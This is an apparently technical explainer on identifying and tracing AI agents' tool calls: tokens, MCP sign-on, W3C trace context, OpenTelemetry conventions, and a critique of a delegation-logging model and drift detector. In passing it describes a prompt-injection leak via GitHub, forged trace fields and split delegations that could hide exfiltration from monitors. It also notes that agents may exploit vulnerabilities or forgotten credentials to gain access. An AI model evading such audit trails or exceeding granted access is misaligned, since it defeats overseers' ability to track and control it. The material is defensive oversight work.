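Another defence is to tie the token to a secret key. NIST notes that anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it, and recommends methods such as Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). With DPoP, the agent's software signs each request with a private key, and the service rejects a token that arrives without a matching signature. A token copied from a log file is then useless without the key. An intruder who controls the machine that holds the key can still use both the token and the key.

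### One sign-on for many MCP servers

In ordinary OAuth, each employee approves each connection separately. A company with 500 employees and 20 MCP servers could have 10,000 approvals spread across the services that hold them. MCP's sign-on extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, moves the decision to the company. It relies on a credential called the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, which NIST classes as an emerging standard.

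After the employee signs in, the AI application requests a grant from the company's sign-on system to use a particular MCP server. The sign-on system checks whether the rules allow this employee to use this application with this server. If they do, it issues a signed, short-lived grant addressed to the authorisation server that protects the MCP server. The application exchanges the grant for an access token, which it uses to call the MCP server. The employee doesn't see a separate approval screen for each server.

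The sign-on system's log serves as an inventory of who connected which application to which server, and when. An administrator can also revoke everyone's access to a server from one place, although tokens already issued may work until they expire.

However, the sign-on system takes no part in the calls that follow, so its log doesn't record whether the agent opened the sales spreadsheet or the pay table. The grant identifies the employee and the AI application but, like MoonPay's approved list, doesn't necessarily distinguish one agent from another. The extension also works only with applications and servers that support it, so it doesn't cover agents that use an API key or a borrowed password.

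The record of who acted can also be lost after a request reaches the MCP server. MCP forbids a server to pass the agent's token on to another service, because that service should accept only tokens intended for it. The server must therefore use a different credential to reach the pay system. If it uses one service account for everybody, the pay system's log again contains only a shared account, even if the company identified both Ortiz and the agent at the MCP server. To keep both names, the MCP server has to do its own token exchange, and the pay system has to accept the resulting token.

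### NIST's agent identity project

Most of these parts existed before AI agents, and NIST plans to show how they fit together. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments on a proposed demonstration project in their February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project would cover telling agents from humans, granting agents access, linking agents to the users who delegate to them, logging actions under the agent's own identity, and tracking where prompts and data came from.

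Several of their questions concern problems that arise only when an agent has many tools. They ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the combined result. Checking access to a single tool can't settle this. They also ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task. A permanent identity makes an agent's history easier to follow, while a temporary one limits the damage if someone steals its credentials. A company can get some of both benefits by keeping the agent's registered name fixed and issuing a new credential for each task. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) favours short-lived identities unique to each agent, with a check at every critical operation.

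*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's August post draws on those responses and mostly covers old mistakes that agents make worse: shared credentials, keys that never expire, and access far broader than the job requires. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for the systems that manage agent identities. The project is meant to produce a practice guide, with example systems that NIST builds from commercially available products.

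The guide will be most useful to companies that control both their agents and the systems those agents reach. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase, which probably excludes cases like Context.ai, where an employee connected an outside product without the company's involvement. A draft submitted to the IETF proposes a hierarchy of registries for agent identities, which might eventually help with external agents, but it is not a standard. A working group of the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops sign-on standards, told NIST in March that people expect finer detail from identity systems than those systems yet provide.

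### What identity leaves open

In the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, giving the agent its own identity would have improved the log but not prevented the leak. The entries would have shown the right agent, acting for the right user, in repositories that both had permission to open. A token limited to the public repository would have kept the agent out of the private ones, but someone would have had to know in advance that the task didn't need them.

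It is often hard to know which permissions an agent will need, because it chooses its steps as it goes. A scope such as "read files" is too broad for most tasks, but a list of exact files may be too narrow. NIST mentions an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets software ask for more specific permissions while a task is under way. Someone or something still has to decide whether to grant each request, and NIST warns that if users always have to decide, they get into the habit of clicking "allow" to keep the work moving.

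NIST also cautions that a tightly limited agent may exploit a vulnerability, or find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. The log entry then shows the account that the credential belongs to instead of the agent that used it. An agent can also get a person's login by asking for it. MCP has a feature for requesting more information from the user during a task. The protocol warns against using this feature for sensitive information, but a user may type in a password anyway.

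Log entries that correctly identify the user and agent may still not identify the task. If Ortiz asks the sales assistant for a quarterly sales summary and, a minute later, for a review of staff costs, both tasks can leave entries with the same user and agent. Opening the pay table may be proper for the cost review but not for the sales summary. To tell which task opened it, an investigator needs each entry to include an identifier for the delegation it belongs to.

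## Following one task from tool to tool

Engineers already use distributed tracing to give log entries in different systems a shared identifier, which helps them find out why a web request that passes through many services was slow or failed. A trace links the records of the operations that one request set off. Each record, called a span, includes the operation's start time, duration and outcome. Tracing doesn't fully solve the problem of Ortiz's two tasks, because a trace usually covers one request while a delegation can cover many. But if the sales summary and the cost review have different trace identifiers, and the pay system logs them, an investigator can tell which request opened the pay table.

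### One identifier, step by step

The usual format for passing trace identifiers between systems comes from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a recommendation of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. Its main field is "traceparent", and one of its sample values is:

```
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The hyphens separate four parts, written in hexadecimal, in which two characters stand for one byte.

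| Part | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version (1 byte) | 00 | The version of the format |
| Trace identifier (16 bytes) | 4bf92f35…0e4736 | The whole trace; it stays the same from system to system |
| Parent identifier (8 bytes) | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | The span of the program that sent this request |
| Flags (1 byte) | 01 | Whether the sender may have recorded its own span; 00 means it did not |

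A trace identifier is sixteen bytes long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Programs can therefore generate identifiers at random, without coordination, and are very unlikely ever to produce the same one twice.

In the sales case, the reading of the pay table could work as follows:

1. **Start.** When Ortiz's request arrives, the agent's software picks a random trace identifier and opens a span for the whole request.
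2. **Send.** The model produces a call to the pay system. The MCP client opens a span for the call and writes the trace identifier and the new span's identifier into the message, in a part named "_meta" that holds information about the message itself.
3. **Read.** The pay system's MCP server finds the value and opens a span of its own. The new span keeps the trace identifier, gets a fresh span identifier, and records the client's span as its parent. That makes it a child span.
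4. **Pass on.** If the server then queries a database, it sends a new traceparent value with the same trace identifier and its own span as the parent.
5. **Assemble.** Each program sends its finished spans to a storage system, which matches parents with children and rebuilds the tree.

The message in step 2, without the fields that don't matter here, looks like this:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
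  "params": {
    "name": "read_table",
    "arguments": { "table": "staff_pay" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The message carries only identifiers. The spans travel separately, so a call can succeed while the record of it goes missing. If every program cooperates, the sales summary produces a single tree:

```
invoke_agent sales-assistant
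├─ chat                             model requests the spreadsheet
├─ execute_tool read_file
│  └─ tools/call read_file          file store's server
├─ chat                             model requests a customer search
├─ execute_tool search_customers
│  └─ tools/call search_customers   customer system's server
├─ chat                             model requests the pay table
├─ execute_tool read_table
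│  └─ tools/call read_table         pay system's server
├─ chat                             model writes the channel message
├─ execute_tool post_message
│  └─ tools/call post_message       chat system's server
└─ chat                             model writes its answer to Ortiz
```

Ten of the 14 spans come from the agent's software and four from the tools' servers. The servers' spans record each call a second time, so a fault in the agent's own log would probably show up as a mismatch between the two.

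### Why the identifier goes inside the message

On the web, traceparent normally travels in a header, a line of information sent ahead of a request's contents. MCP can't rely on headers because many MCP servers run on the same computer as the agent and exchange plain text with it directly, without a web request. "_meta" is part of the message, so it works for both local and remote servers. Cole's *Meta Field Propagation Conventions* makes a similar case for another agent protocol, arguing that the same tracing software can then serve both.

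MCP normally requires a prefix on field names in "_meta" so that different developers' fields don't clash. Cole (2025), in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions*, proposed exempting three fields: traceparent, tracestate (which holds tracing vendors' own details) and baggage. Several development kits and gateways already used the plain names. If others had added a prefix, a server looking for one name would have missed an identifier stored under the other, and the trace would have split. MCP's July 2026 revision adopted the exemption.

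A development kit that supports these fields doesn't necessarily produce spans. The change that added them to MCP's Ruby kit, *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, guarantees that the fields reach the server's code but includes no tracing software, following the TypeScript kit's approach. The server's developer still has to add something that reads the fields and creates spans. If a buyer asks only whether a server "supports trace context", the vendor may therefore truthfully say yes even though the server creates no spans.

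### Carrying the user's and agent's names

W3C forbids personal information in traceparent and tracestate, so a company that wants to send names along with a request needs the third field. Baggage is a list of names and values that each system should pass on to the next. For the sales summary it could be:

```
userId=ortiz,agentId=sales-assistant
```

W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024) uses a user identifier as an example of what a company might want in its logs. It doesn't define any names, so the company must make sure all its systems write "userId" and not "user" or "uid". A system must pass on the whole list if the list has no more than 64 entries and 8,192 bytes. Beyond either limit, the system may drop entries in any order, so a long list could lose the user identifier and keep something trivial. The document is only a candidate recommendation, which W3C has not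 endorsed.

Baggage values appear in a program's logs only if the program copies them into its own spans or log entries. Baggage can supply information that tokens leave out. For example, an MCP server that reaches the pay system through a shared service account could send Ortiz's name in baggage, and the pay system could log it beside the account. Baggage has no signature, so the name wouldn't prove Ortiz's involvement, and the pay system shouldn't use it to decide on access.

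### What goes into a span

Shared identifiers join spans into a tree, but investigators also need common names for the spans' contents so they can search them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains formats and software for traces and logs, publishes a set of these names, called "semantic conventions". The names for agents and models begin with "gen_ai", short for generative AI. The table draws on OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and its list of MCP attributes.

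| Attribute | What it records | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.operation.name | The kind of operation, such as "invoke_agent" | Required |
| gen_ai.provider.name | The model's provider | Required |
| gen_ai.agent.id, .name and .version | Which agent ran | If applicable or available |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | The conversation that the work belongs to | If available |
| mcp.method.name | The kind of MCP request, such as "tools/call" | MCP requests |
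| mcp.resource.uri | The address of a resource, such as a file | Requests to read or follow an MCP resource |
| gen_ai.system_instructions, gen_ai.input.messages | The text given to the model | Only if the operator turns it on |

A span can follow these conventions without identifying the agent, because only the operation and the provider are always required. A company that wants to match traces with its inventory should have its own rule requiring the agent's identifier in spans, and use the same identifier in the inventory.

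Choosing what to leave out matters even more. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that tracing software by default captures neither prompts nor tool arguments, since they may contain sensitive data. In the sample message above, "staff_pay" is an argument. If the company keeps sales and pay data in one database behind a general "read_table" tool, the default trace shows that the agent read two tables but not that one was the pay table. The company could give restricted data its own tool, such as "read_pay_table", so that the tool's name shows what the agent opened. It could also log the table's name but not its contents, or capture full arguments only for a few sensitive tools.

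Not all tracing software uses OpenTelemetry's names. Several projects invented their own before OpenTelemetry's were usable. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, compares how closely about a dozen projects follow the conventions. OpenInference uses names that begin with "llm", and its adapter strips OpenTelemetry's names from spans that already had them. Langfuse's adapter also strips OpenTelemetry's names and uses its own. Spring AI uses the right names but stores every value as text, including numbers. Pydantic AI, AWS Strands and Microsoft's Agent Framework came close to full compliance. These are one engineer's rankings, and his employer sells a product that reads OpenTelemetry data, but his advice to inspect the raw spans before trusting a claim of compatibility is easy to follow.

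Groves also warns that one non-compliant layer breaks the whole chain, which is too strong if the layer only uses different names, because the links between spans depend on traceparent. Different names do make searches incomplete. If an investigator searches for every span from "sales-assistant" using OpenTelemetry's field for agent names, the results will omit spans from software that stores the name elsewhere, without any error message.

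### Names that can still change

OpenTelemetry's own pages contradict Business Tech Navigator's report that it released a stable version of its AI conventions. A stable version would mean that developers could rely on the names not to change. The document on agent spans has the status "Development", and in June 2026 the front page of the separate repository for the conventions had the notice "No releases published". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, found the same status and still no release on 21 August. The posts on OpenTelemetry's blog (2026) from late October to mid-November don't announce a stable version either.

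The conventions are therefore best treated as still in development. The mistake may have arisen because OpenTelemetry moved them into that repository in June. The move let them develop on their own schedule but did not make them final.

This is a minor nuisance for everyday debugging, because engineers mostly look at recent traces and can update their searches, but an auditor may need to search several years of records. The attribute for a model's provider used to be "gen_ai.system" and is now "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for only one name can miss part of the history. OpenTelemetry also tells existing tracing software to keep producing the older names unless the operator switches to the new ones, so two programs in the same company can use different names on the same day. Storing the convention version with each span would let a later investigator translate between the old and new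 names.

### What MCP's July 2026 revision changed

Before July 2026, an MCP client and server opened a session with an introductory exchange. Over the web, a header then carried the session's identifier, which someone reading a server's log could use to group calls. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of the exchange and the identifier, the documentation of the trace fields, and the retirement of the built-in logging feature.

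Losing session identifiers matters less than it sounds for joining logs across tools, because each session covered only one client's connection to one server. The sales assistant's four connections had four unrelated session identifiers, so an investigator couldn't use them to connect the pay table with the chat message. A trace identifier can do that because the agent sends the same one to all four servers.

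The client should also now give its name and version with every call, rather than only once at the start of the session. A reader can then understand a log entry without searching for the opening exchange, which may be on a different machine or already deleted. But the client supplies these details itself, so they don't prove which application made the call.

The trace fields are a documented convention, but clients don't have to send them. If a client leaves them out, anyone investigating a single server will find neither a session identifier nor a trace identifier in its log to group calls by. OpenTelemetry still lists an attribute for the MCP session, but a report that groups calls by it will have no session data for clients and servers that have moved to the new version.

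Servers that must keep data between calls, such as the state of a half-finished export, now issue a handle, a short identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument in later calls. The Model Context Protocol recommends this partly because the handle is visible to the model, which can pass it from one tool to another. A handle can therefore link calls in a log, sometimes across tools. But default tracing leaves out arguments, including the handle, so the server's developer has to log the handle as a separate field for it to appear.

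The end of built-in logging has a similar effect. That feature let a server send log messages about a tool's activity to the client, where the agent's operator could read them. The suggested replacements are OpenTelemetry or, for local servers, the error output that programs on the same computer can read. When an outside company runs the server, its OpenTelemetry data normally goes to that company's storage, so the agent's operator may have less information about the call than before unless the two companies agree to share the data. The old feature will keep working for at least twelve months, which gives them some time to arrange this.

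### How a trace breaks

**A server drops the identifier.** As W3C prescribes, a program that receives no traceparent value, or a malformed one, starts a new trace. Suppose the pay system's MCP server ignores "_meta" but its database has tracing software. The database query is then missing from the tree for Ortiz's request and appears as a separate trace, with nothing to connect the two. No alarm goes off, because all the work that the tracing software detected is on record.

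A task's trace is sometimes split deliberately. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends giving each sub-agent its own trace, linked to its parent's, so that the parent's trace stays short enough to read. This works well if the software records the link when it starts the sub-agent. Without the link, an investigator who begins with the sub-agent's trace can't find the person who asked for the work.

**Sampling discards spans.** Storing every span is expensive, so operators often keep only a sample. Suppose the agent and the four servers each keep a random 10% of traces, chosen independently. Only one task in 100,000 will have a complete trace. If the servers instead follow the agent's choice, which the agent can signal through the flag in traceparent, one task in ten will. W3C recommends this but doesn't require it, partly because a server shouldn't have to trust every caller. A later version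 of the standard adds a second flag, which indicates that the trace identifier is random. As Sundaram explains, systems can then use the identifier for sampling. If they all keep the traces whose identifiers fall in the same range, their samples match.

Even a well-coordinated sample of one in ten leaves nine tasks in ten without a trace. Some systems wait until a request has finished and keep the trace only if it was slow or failed. That suits engineers, but it can miss a sales summary that leaks pay data, because the request may finish quickly and without errors. For tasks that touch restricted data, a company needs to keep either every trace or a separate, unsampled audit log with the trace identifier in each entry.

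**Retries can look like separate work.** The July revision removed the ability to resume a broken response. If the connection fails while the chat system is answering, the client has to send the call again as a new request with a new identifier. The chat system may already have posted the message, so it could appear in the channel twice. If the client keeps the trace identifier and opens a new span for the second attempt, the trace shows two attempts at one step. If it starts a new trace, the log shows two apparently unrelated posts.

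The revision also makes some ordinary calls look like retries. When a tool needs the user's confirmation, the server returns a request for it, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Someone counting calls would find two for a single action. The server can include its own identifier in the exchange to link the two calls.

**Outside companies return no spans.** If the chat system belongs to another company, the sales assistant can send it a trace identifier, but the resulting spans stay with that company. The agent's side of the trace shows when the call left, when the answer arrived and whether it reported an error. After an incident, the customer can ask the supplier to search for the identifier, which may help if the supplier stored it.

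Tracing helps much less against an intruder. Only software set up for tracing produces spans, and a thief with a valid token can call a service directly from another program. The attacker who used stolen Drift tokens to export Cloudflare's data had no reason to send Cloudflare's trace identifiers, so the export could appear in Salesforce's log but not in any trace at Cloudflare.

**Anyone can forge the fields.** A traceparent value has no signature, so a program that has seen a trace identifier can attach it to unrelated requests. W3C warns that an attacker could use forged identifiers to make monitoring data unusable, or mark a flood of requests for recording and run up the victim's tracing bill. A false name in baggage could make it look as if Ortiz had asked for something she hadn't. Where the company has a signed token that identifies the user and the agent, it should log the names from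 the token and treat any names in baggage as unverified.

**Baggage can leak confidential data.** Systems pass baggage on by default, so a user's name can reach every outside tool the agent calls, and then those tools' suppliers. The Agentic AI Foundation advises limiting baggage to a few harmless values, such as whether a request is a test. W3C recommends keeping confidential data out of baggage or removing the field from requests that leave a trusted group of systems. The specification's developers declined to define such a group in the discussion of W3C's *Distributed Tracing WG*, saying it differs for each application, so each company has to set the boundary itself. A gateway is convenient for this because it can strip baggage from outgoing calls and replace the names in incoming calls with names from a verified token.

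If two outside tools receive the same trace identifier, their operators could compare logs and work out that the calls belonged to one task, which weakens the separation between servers that MCP is designed to maintain. W3C considers the privacy risk of traceparent theoretical, but allows a company to avoid it by starting a new trace at its boundary. The company then has to store which outside identifier corresponds to which internal one, or it won't be able to follow the task across that boundary itself.

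### How much of the work traces cover

No one seems to have published a figure for how often traces of agents' work are complete in real deployments. The specifications describe what compliant software should do, and Groves grades the software that produces spans, not the companies that run it. Support was uneven in 2026. According to OpenTelemetry's May post on model calls, the coding assistant VS Code Copilot produced traces, while OpenAI's Codex exported logs and metrics, and Anthropic's Claude Code had traces only in a trial version.

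A company can measure its coverage because both sides of a tool call should leave a span. If the agent's software recorded 1,000 calls to MCP servers in a week, and 870 of them have a matching span from the server, coverage is 87%. The figure is more useful when broken down by server, since a server that ignores "_meta" won't produce a matching span for any call. If all 130 missing spans were from the pay system, the overall figure would hide a serious gap in coverage of the company's most sensitive tool.

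This check has to include calls that the agent's software never recorded. Another OpenTelemetry post, from November 2026, points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The tools' own audit logs can help distinguish the two if they store trace identifiers. An entry under the sales assistant's account with no trace identifier could come from a server that dropped the identifier, an agent running code with a stored access token, or someone else using the account.

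## Working out which actions belong to the same grant of authority

A delegation that lasts for weeks leaves many separate traces, even if each is complete. Suppose Ortiz asks the sales assistant on 1 January to keep the fourth-quarter summary up to date until the end of the month. The agent runs every morning, and each run produces a new trace. If somebody later finds pay figures in the chat channel, the company will want to know everything the agent did under that instruction. It will have to find all 31 traces and leave out whatever else the agent did for Ortiz in January.

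A trace can also contain more than one delegation. If the sales assistant asks the finance department's agent for a figure, that agent may open the ledger under authority it holds from the finance director. That action belongs to the trace of Ortiz's request but not to Ortiz's grant of authority. Mishra and Sharad therefore want companies to record whose authority each call used, and to keep this separate from the record of which call led to which. They also prove that companies cannot always work out whose authority a call used from logs and traces that have no field for the delegation.

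### Five events, 52 groupings

One of their examples has five log entries from Docs, a document service, and Slack, a chat service. The same user and the same copy of the agent produced all five within a short time.

| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Docs: read document D1 | T1 |
| 2 | Slack: search the sales channel | T2 |
| 3 | Docs: read document D2 | T3 |
| 4 | Slack: post a draft summary in the sales channel | T4 |
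| 5 | Docs: write a report | T5 |

Grouping the entries by time gives one task, because they are close together. Grouping by tool gives two tasks, with events 1, 3 and 5 in Docs and events 2 and 4 in Slack. Grouping by trace gives five tasks of one event each. The entries are consistent with all of these groupings and with any other. For instance, the agent may have read D1, searched Slack and posted the draft for one task, and read D2 and written the report for another. Five events can be divided into groups in 52 ways, and ten events in 115,975.

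The 52 possible groupings are not equally likely. A draft posted in a channel shortly after a search of that channel probably belongs with the search. But suppose D2 is confidential, and the user approved its use in the report but not in Slack. The log entries would be the same whether the five events were one task or two. If they were one task, the agent read a confidential document and then posted a summary that may draw on it. If they were two, the agent may have done exactly what the user wanted.

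### What the proof establishes

If a set of records shows who acted, on what, when, and which call led to which, but not the delegation, then no method that uses only those records can determine how the events were really divided between delegations. The same events could be divided between two delegations in different ways, and the records would be identical because no field depends on the division. With just two events, the divisions used in the proof only swap the delegations' names, but with three or more, they can also differ in which events are grouped together.

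This result shows only that an unrecorded field cannot always be recovered, not how often a good guess would be right. The same argument applies to anything else the logs omit.

The proof also assumes that no existing field identifies the delegation, which isn't true everywhere. A company might start a fresh copy of the agent for each delegation and log that copy's identifier, or issue separate access tokens for each delegation and have every tool log which token it received. Either practice would separate Ortiz's sales summary from the review of staff costs without any new kind of record. The proof does rule out a general method of working out the delegation later, so a company that needs to know reliably which delegation an action belonged to has to record it in some form while the agent is working.

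### Grouping by time or by session

Without such a field, analysts often group log entries by account and time. Suppose the sales assistant makes four calls for the sales summary, with gaps of 9, 9 and 12 seconds. After another 25 seconds, it starts the staff-cost review, making two calls eight seconds apart. An analyst who joins entries no more than five seconds apart gets six tasks of one call each. With a limit of 30 seconds, the two tasks merge, and a pay table that the agent opened for the cost review seems to belong to the sales summary. A limit of 15 seconds separates the tasks correctly, but to choose it the analyst would already have to know which calls belong to which task. If the agent works on both tasks at once and their calls alternate, no limit separates them correctly.

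Session identifiers are better evidence because software records them as the work happens. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes entries that mark the actor as an AI agent, name the person who started the work, and give the agent's session identifier if there was one. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced in March that commits (saved sets of changes to code) by its coding agent now contain a permanent link to the session's log. A reviewer can find out in a few clicks which session changed a line of code and who asked for it. That works well inside GitHub, but a pay system or chat service from another supplier won't have the session identifier in its log unless someone arranges to pass it on.

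Mishra and Sharad add that one delegation can produce several sessions, because sub-agents in other software open their own and a retry may start a new one. A plain session identifier doesn't show that one session got its authority from another. One session can also cover several delegations, as when Ortiz asks for the sales summary and the cost review in the same chat. The conversation identifier in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the same limitation.

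Developers who need more than this tend to invent their own labels. AI modules for Drupal, a system for building websites, store thread and parent identifiers in tags with special prefixes. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, an entry in Drupal's issue tracker, reports that the convention is undocumented and has no owner, so each dashboard has to decode the tags and rebuild the grouping. One change had already introduced a prefix that no existing program could read.

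### Recording the delegation at the gateway

Mishra and Sharad propose a standard form for agents' log entries, which they call the Common Information Model (CIM). A gateway writes one entry, or event, for each tool call that passes through it. For the sales summary it would work as follows:

1. **Issue.** When Ortiz gives the instruction, the gateway creates a delegation identifier and ties it to Ortiz's signed-in identity and the time.
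2. **Attach.** The gateway adds that identifier to the event for every call made under the instruction, whichever tool receives the call and however many days later.
3. **Link.** If the sales assistant starts a sub-agent to draw charts, the sub-agent can get its own delegation identifier, and its events point back to the parent's.
4. **Translate.** Fixed rules turn each tool's own operation names into a small set of shared verbs. "Get" and "download" become "read", for example, and creating a link to a document becomes "share".
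5. **Mark what is missing.** If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway still records it, with the delegation marked "unknown".

The event for the pay table might look like this, with readable names in place of random identifiers:

```
{
  "time": "2027-01-04T08:00:23Z",
  "event_id": "e3",
  "delegation_id": "q4-summary",
  "delegation_parent_id": null,
  "principal": { "user_id": "ortiz" },
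  "agent": { "agent_id": "sales-assistant" },
  "tool": { "name": "pay-system", "operation": "read_table" },
  "action": { "semantic": "read" },
  "resource": { "id": "staff_pay", "sensitivity_label": "restricted" }
}
```

An analyst can list everything the agent did under the January instruction by filtering for "q4-summary" and any delegations that descend from it. Each event can also include trace identifiers, so the analyst can see both the authority the agent acted under and the sequence of calls.

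The "unknown" mark lets the company count calls with no recorded delegation and find out which agents they come from, though the count leaves out calls that bypass the gateway. If the field were left blank instead, a search would silently skip the event, and the blank could mean either that the call had no delegation or that some program lost it.

CIM requires fewer fields than the example contains. Every event must have a time, an event identifier, a delegation, a user, an agent, a tool and a verb. The resource, its sensitivity and the link to a parent delegation are optional. A log could therefore meet the minimum but show only that the sales assistant read something in the pay system. A company that wants to answer questions about pay data has to make the resource and its sensitivity compulsory.

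Organizations also need to settle which verbs to use for actions. CIM's basic set is "read", "write", "share" and "invoke" (which covers starting an operation such as a scheduled job). Mishra and Sharad also give a longer list of twelve. Their sample events record a query to a customer database as "search", which is only on the longer list, so an analyst who counted "read" events would miss it.

Attaching the right identifier is the hardest part. If the sales assistant works on the sales summary and the cost review at the same time, the gateway receives calls from one agent acting for one user. It can tell the tasks apart only if the agent's software labels each call correctly or uses a separate connection or token for each task. The gateway can reject an identifier it never issued, and it can raise an alert if one identifier appears with two different users. But both tasks belong to Ortiz,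 so neither check detects the error if the software attaches one task's identifier to a call for the other. Running each delegation in its own copy of the agent avoids this error and keeps the cost review's pay figures out of the model's context while it writes the sales summary.

Somebody also has to decide where one delegation ends and the next begins. If Ortiz reads the summary and types "now add staff costs", that could be a new grant of authority, an extension of the old one, or a request the old one already covered. Software will split one job across dozens of identifiers if it treats every message as a new delegation, and will group unrelated jobs together if it never starts a new one.

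A user could exploit that choice. Mishra and Sharad describe an insider who wants to send ten sensitive documents out of the company. The insider issues ten delegations to read one document each and an eleventh to share them all, so no single delegation looks alarming. Because every event also names the user, an analyst can still search for everything that person's agents read and shared, but must again guess which period to search. An unusual number of short delegations from one person is also a clue, though a busy manager might produce the same pattern.

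### When an agent's reach grows without new approval

Once events are linked to a delegation, software can track how the agent's use of it changes. For each delegation, including any that descend from it, Mishra and Sharad collect every combination of tool type, verb, kind of data and sensitivity that the agent has used, and call this set the envelope. The delegation has drifted if the envelope grows in a way the company cares about, such as a new kind of data, a first write or share, or a higher sensitivity, and nobody has approved a wider scope. The test doesn't require reading prompts or file contents.

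Their sketch of a detector takes the early steps of a task as the baseline. With plausible sensitivity labels, and the first two steps as the baseline, the sales summary looks like this:

| Step | Combination | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the sales spreadsheet | File store, read, sales data, internal | Part of the baseline |
| 2. Search for customer segments | Customer system, read, customer data, confidential | Part of the baseline |
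| 3. Read the pay table | Pay system, read, pay data, restricted | New kind of data and higher sensitivity |
| 4. Post in the channel | Chat system, share, message, internal | First share |

Nobody approved a wider scope between steps 2 and 4, so both of the later steps count as drift. But the result depends heavily on where the baseline ends. If it contains only the first step, the customer search also counts as drift, although Mishra and Sharad consider it a plausible part of the job. If it contains the first three, opening the pay table counts as normal. A delegation that runs every morning for a month gives the detector more to learn from, but this does not help if the agent opens the pay table on the first morning, because that access becomes part of the baseline.

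The detector raises an alarm only for high-impact changes. Mishra and Sharad's examples are sharing outside the company and writing to sensitive data. The sales case involves neither, because the agent read the pay table without changing it and posted in an internal channel. A company that used only those examples would get no alarm in this case. To get one, it would need to add reads of restricted data and posts to large audiences. Their envelope doesn't record the audience, so a message to the managers' channel looks the same as a message to half the company. CIM has an optional field for the type of recipient, which a company could include.

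Another problem is that the detector checks for an approval that comes after the envelope has grown. Read literally, this rule would raise an alarm even if Ortiz had approved the use of pay data beforehand, and would cancel the alarm if someone approved it a day late. A company should want approval beforehand, because a late approval may explain what happened but comes after the data has already moved.

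Ordinary summaries often end with a post, so a rule that flags the first share would flag many harmless tasks. Mishra and Sharad didn't measure how often their detector catches real problems or raises false alarms. Comparing each step with the scope the user approved would probably work better than comparing it with the agent's earlier behaviour. For the sales summary, that scope might be sales data, customer data and the managers' channel. The pay table would then stand out whether the agent opened it first or last.

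### What the experiment measured

Mishra and Sharad work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for analysing logs. To measure how badly existing methods perform without a delegation field, they generated artificial logs for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with a million files for the agents to use. They ran three workflows 3,000 times each. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and then writes up the results. In the second, an agent starts sub-agents and passes authority to them. In the third, an agent retries failed steps and backtracks. Between 60% and 80% of events had a trace identifier, depending on the tool.

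The evaluation compares CIM with three baselines. The first groups events by trace. The second groups them by time window, using whichever of five seconds, 30 seconds and two minutes did best. The third, a hybrid, starts from traces and sessions and merges them by time, user, agent and tool, which approximates what security teams do now.

Recall is the share of a delegation's events that a method puts in the right group. The table below gives the median recall across delegations, with the 5th percentile in brackets to show how the method does on difficult cases. It also gives the median ambiguity, which Mishra and Sharad define as the number of groupings that fit the logs.

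| Workflow and measure | Traces only | Time window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads: recall | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Parallel reads: ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Sub-agents: recall | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Sub-agents: ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Retries: recall | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |
| Retries: ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |

CIM scores 1 on both measures throughout.

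The clearest result is that traces alone recover little of a delegation. In the workflows with parallel reads and retries, a typical delegation was split into 35 and 55 unconnected pieces, so any one trace held only a few per cent of it. The direction of the effect is believable because retries and parallel calls do break traces up, but its size comes from settings that Mishra and Sharad chose for their generator, such as up to ten retries per step. They present those settings as a stress test, not as typical use.

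The researchers acknowledge that the perfect score of their own method, CIM, is almost uninformative. The gateway attaches the delegation identifier and was also the source of the correct answers, so CIM was bound to match those answers. The score also covers only events that the gateway recorded. The simulation sent about 80% of calls through the gateway, so recall over all events would have been nearer 0.8. The smallest delegations had 20 events, and if the missing events were spread at random, only about 1% of delegations that size would have had a complete record.

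The hybrid's perfect recall is no more reassuring, because recall doesn't penalise a method for merging unrelated events. If events 1, 2 and 4 in the earlier Docs and Slack example were one delegation and events 3 and 5 another, a method that put all five into one group would find every event of both delegations and score 1 for each. But two of the five events it returned would be wrong for the first delegation, and three would be wrong for the second. Mishra and Sharad say that the baselines merge too much as well as too little, but they report no measure of precision, the share of returned events that belong to the delegation.

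The ambiguity figures are hard to interpret. All three baselines used the same logs, so the number of groupings that fit those logs should be the same for each. It should also be enormous, since 20 events can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways. The figures must measure something narrower, perhaps the number of candidate groups each method produces. A low score doesn't mean a method is right, because grouping by trace has an ambiguity of 1 in the parallel workflow but finds only 6% of the events.

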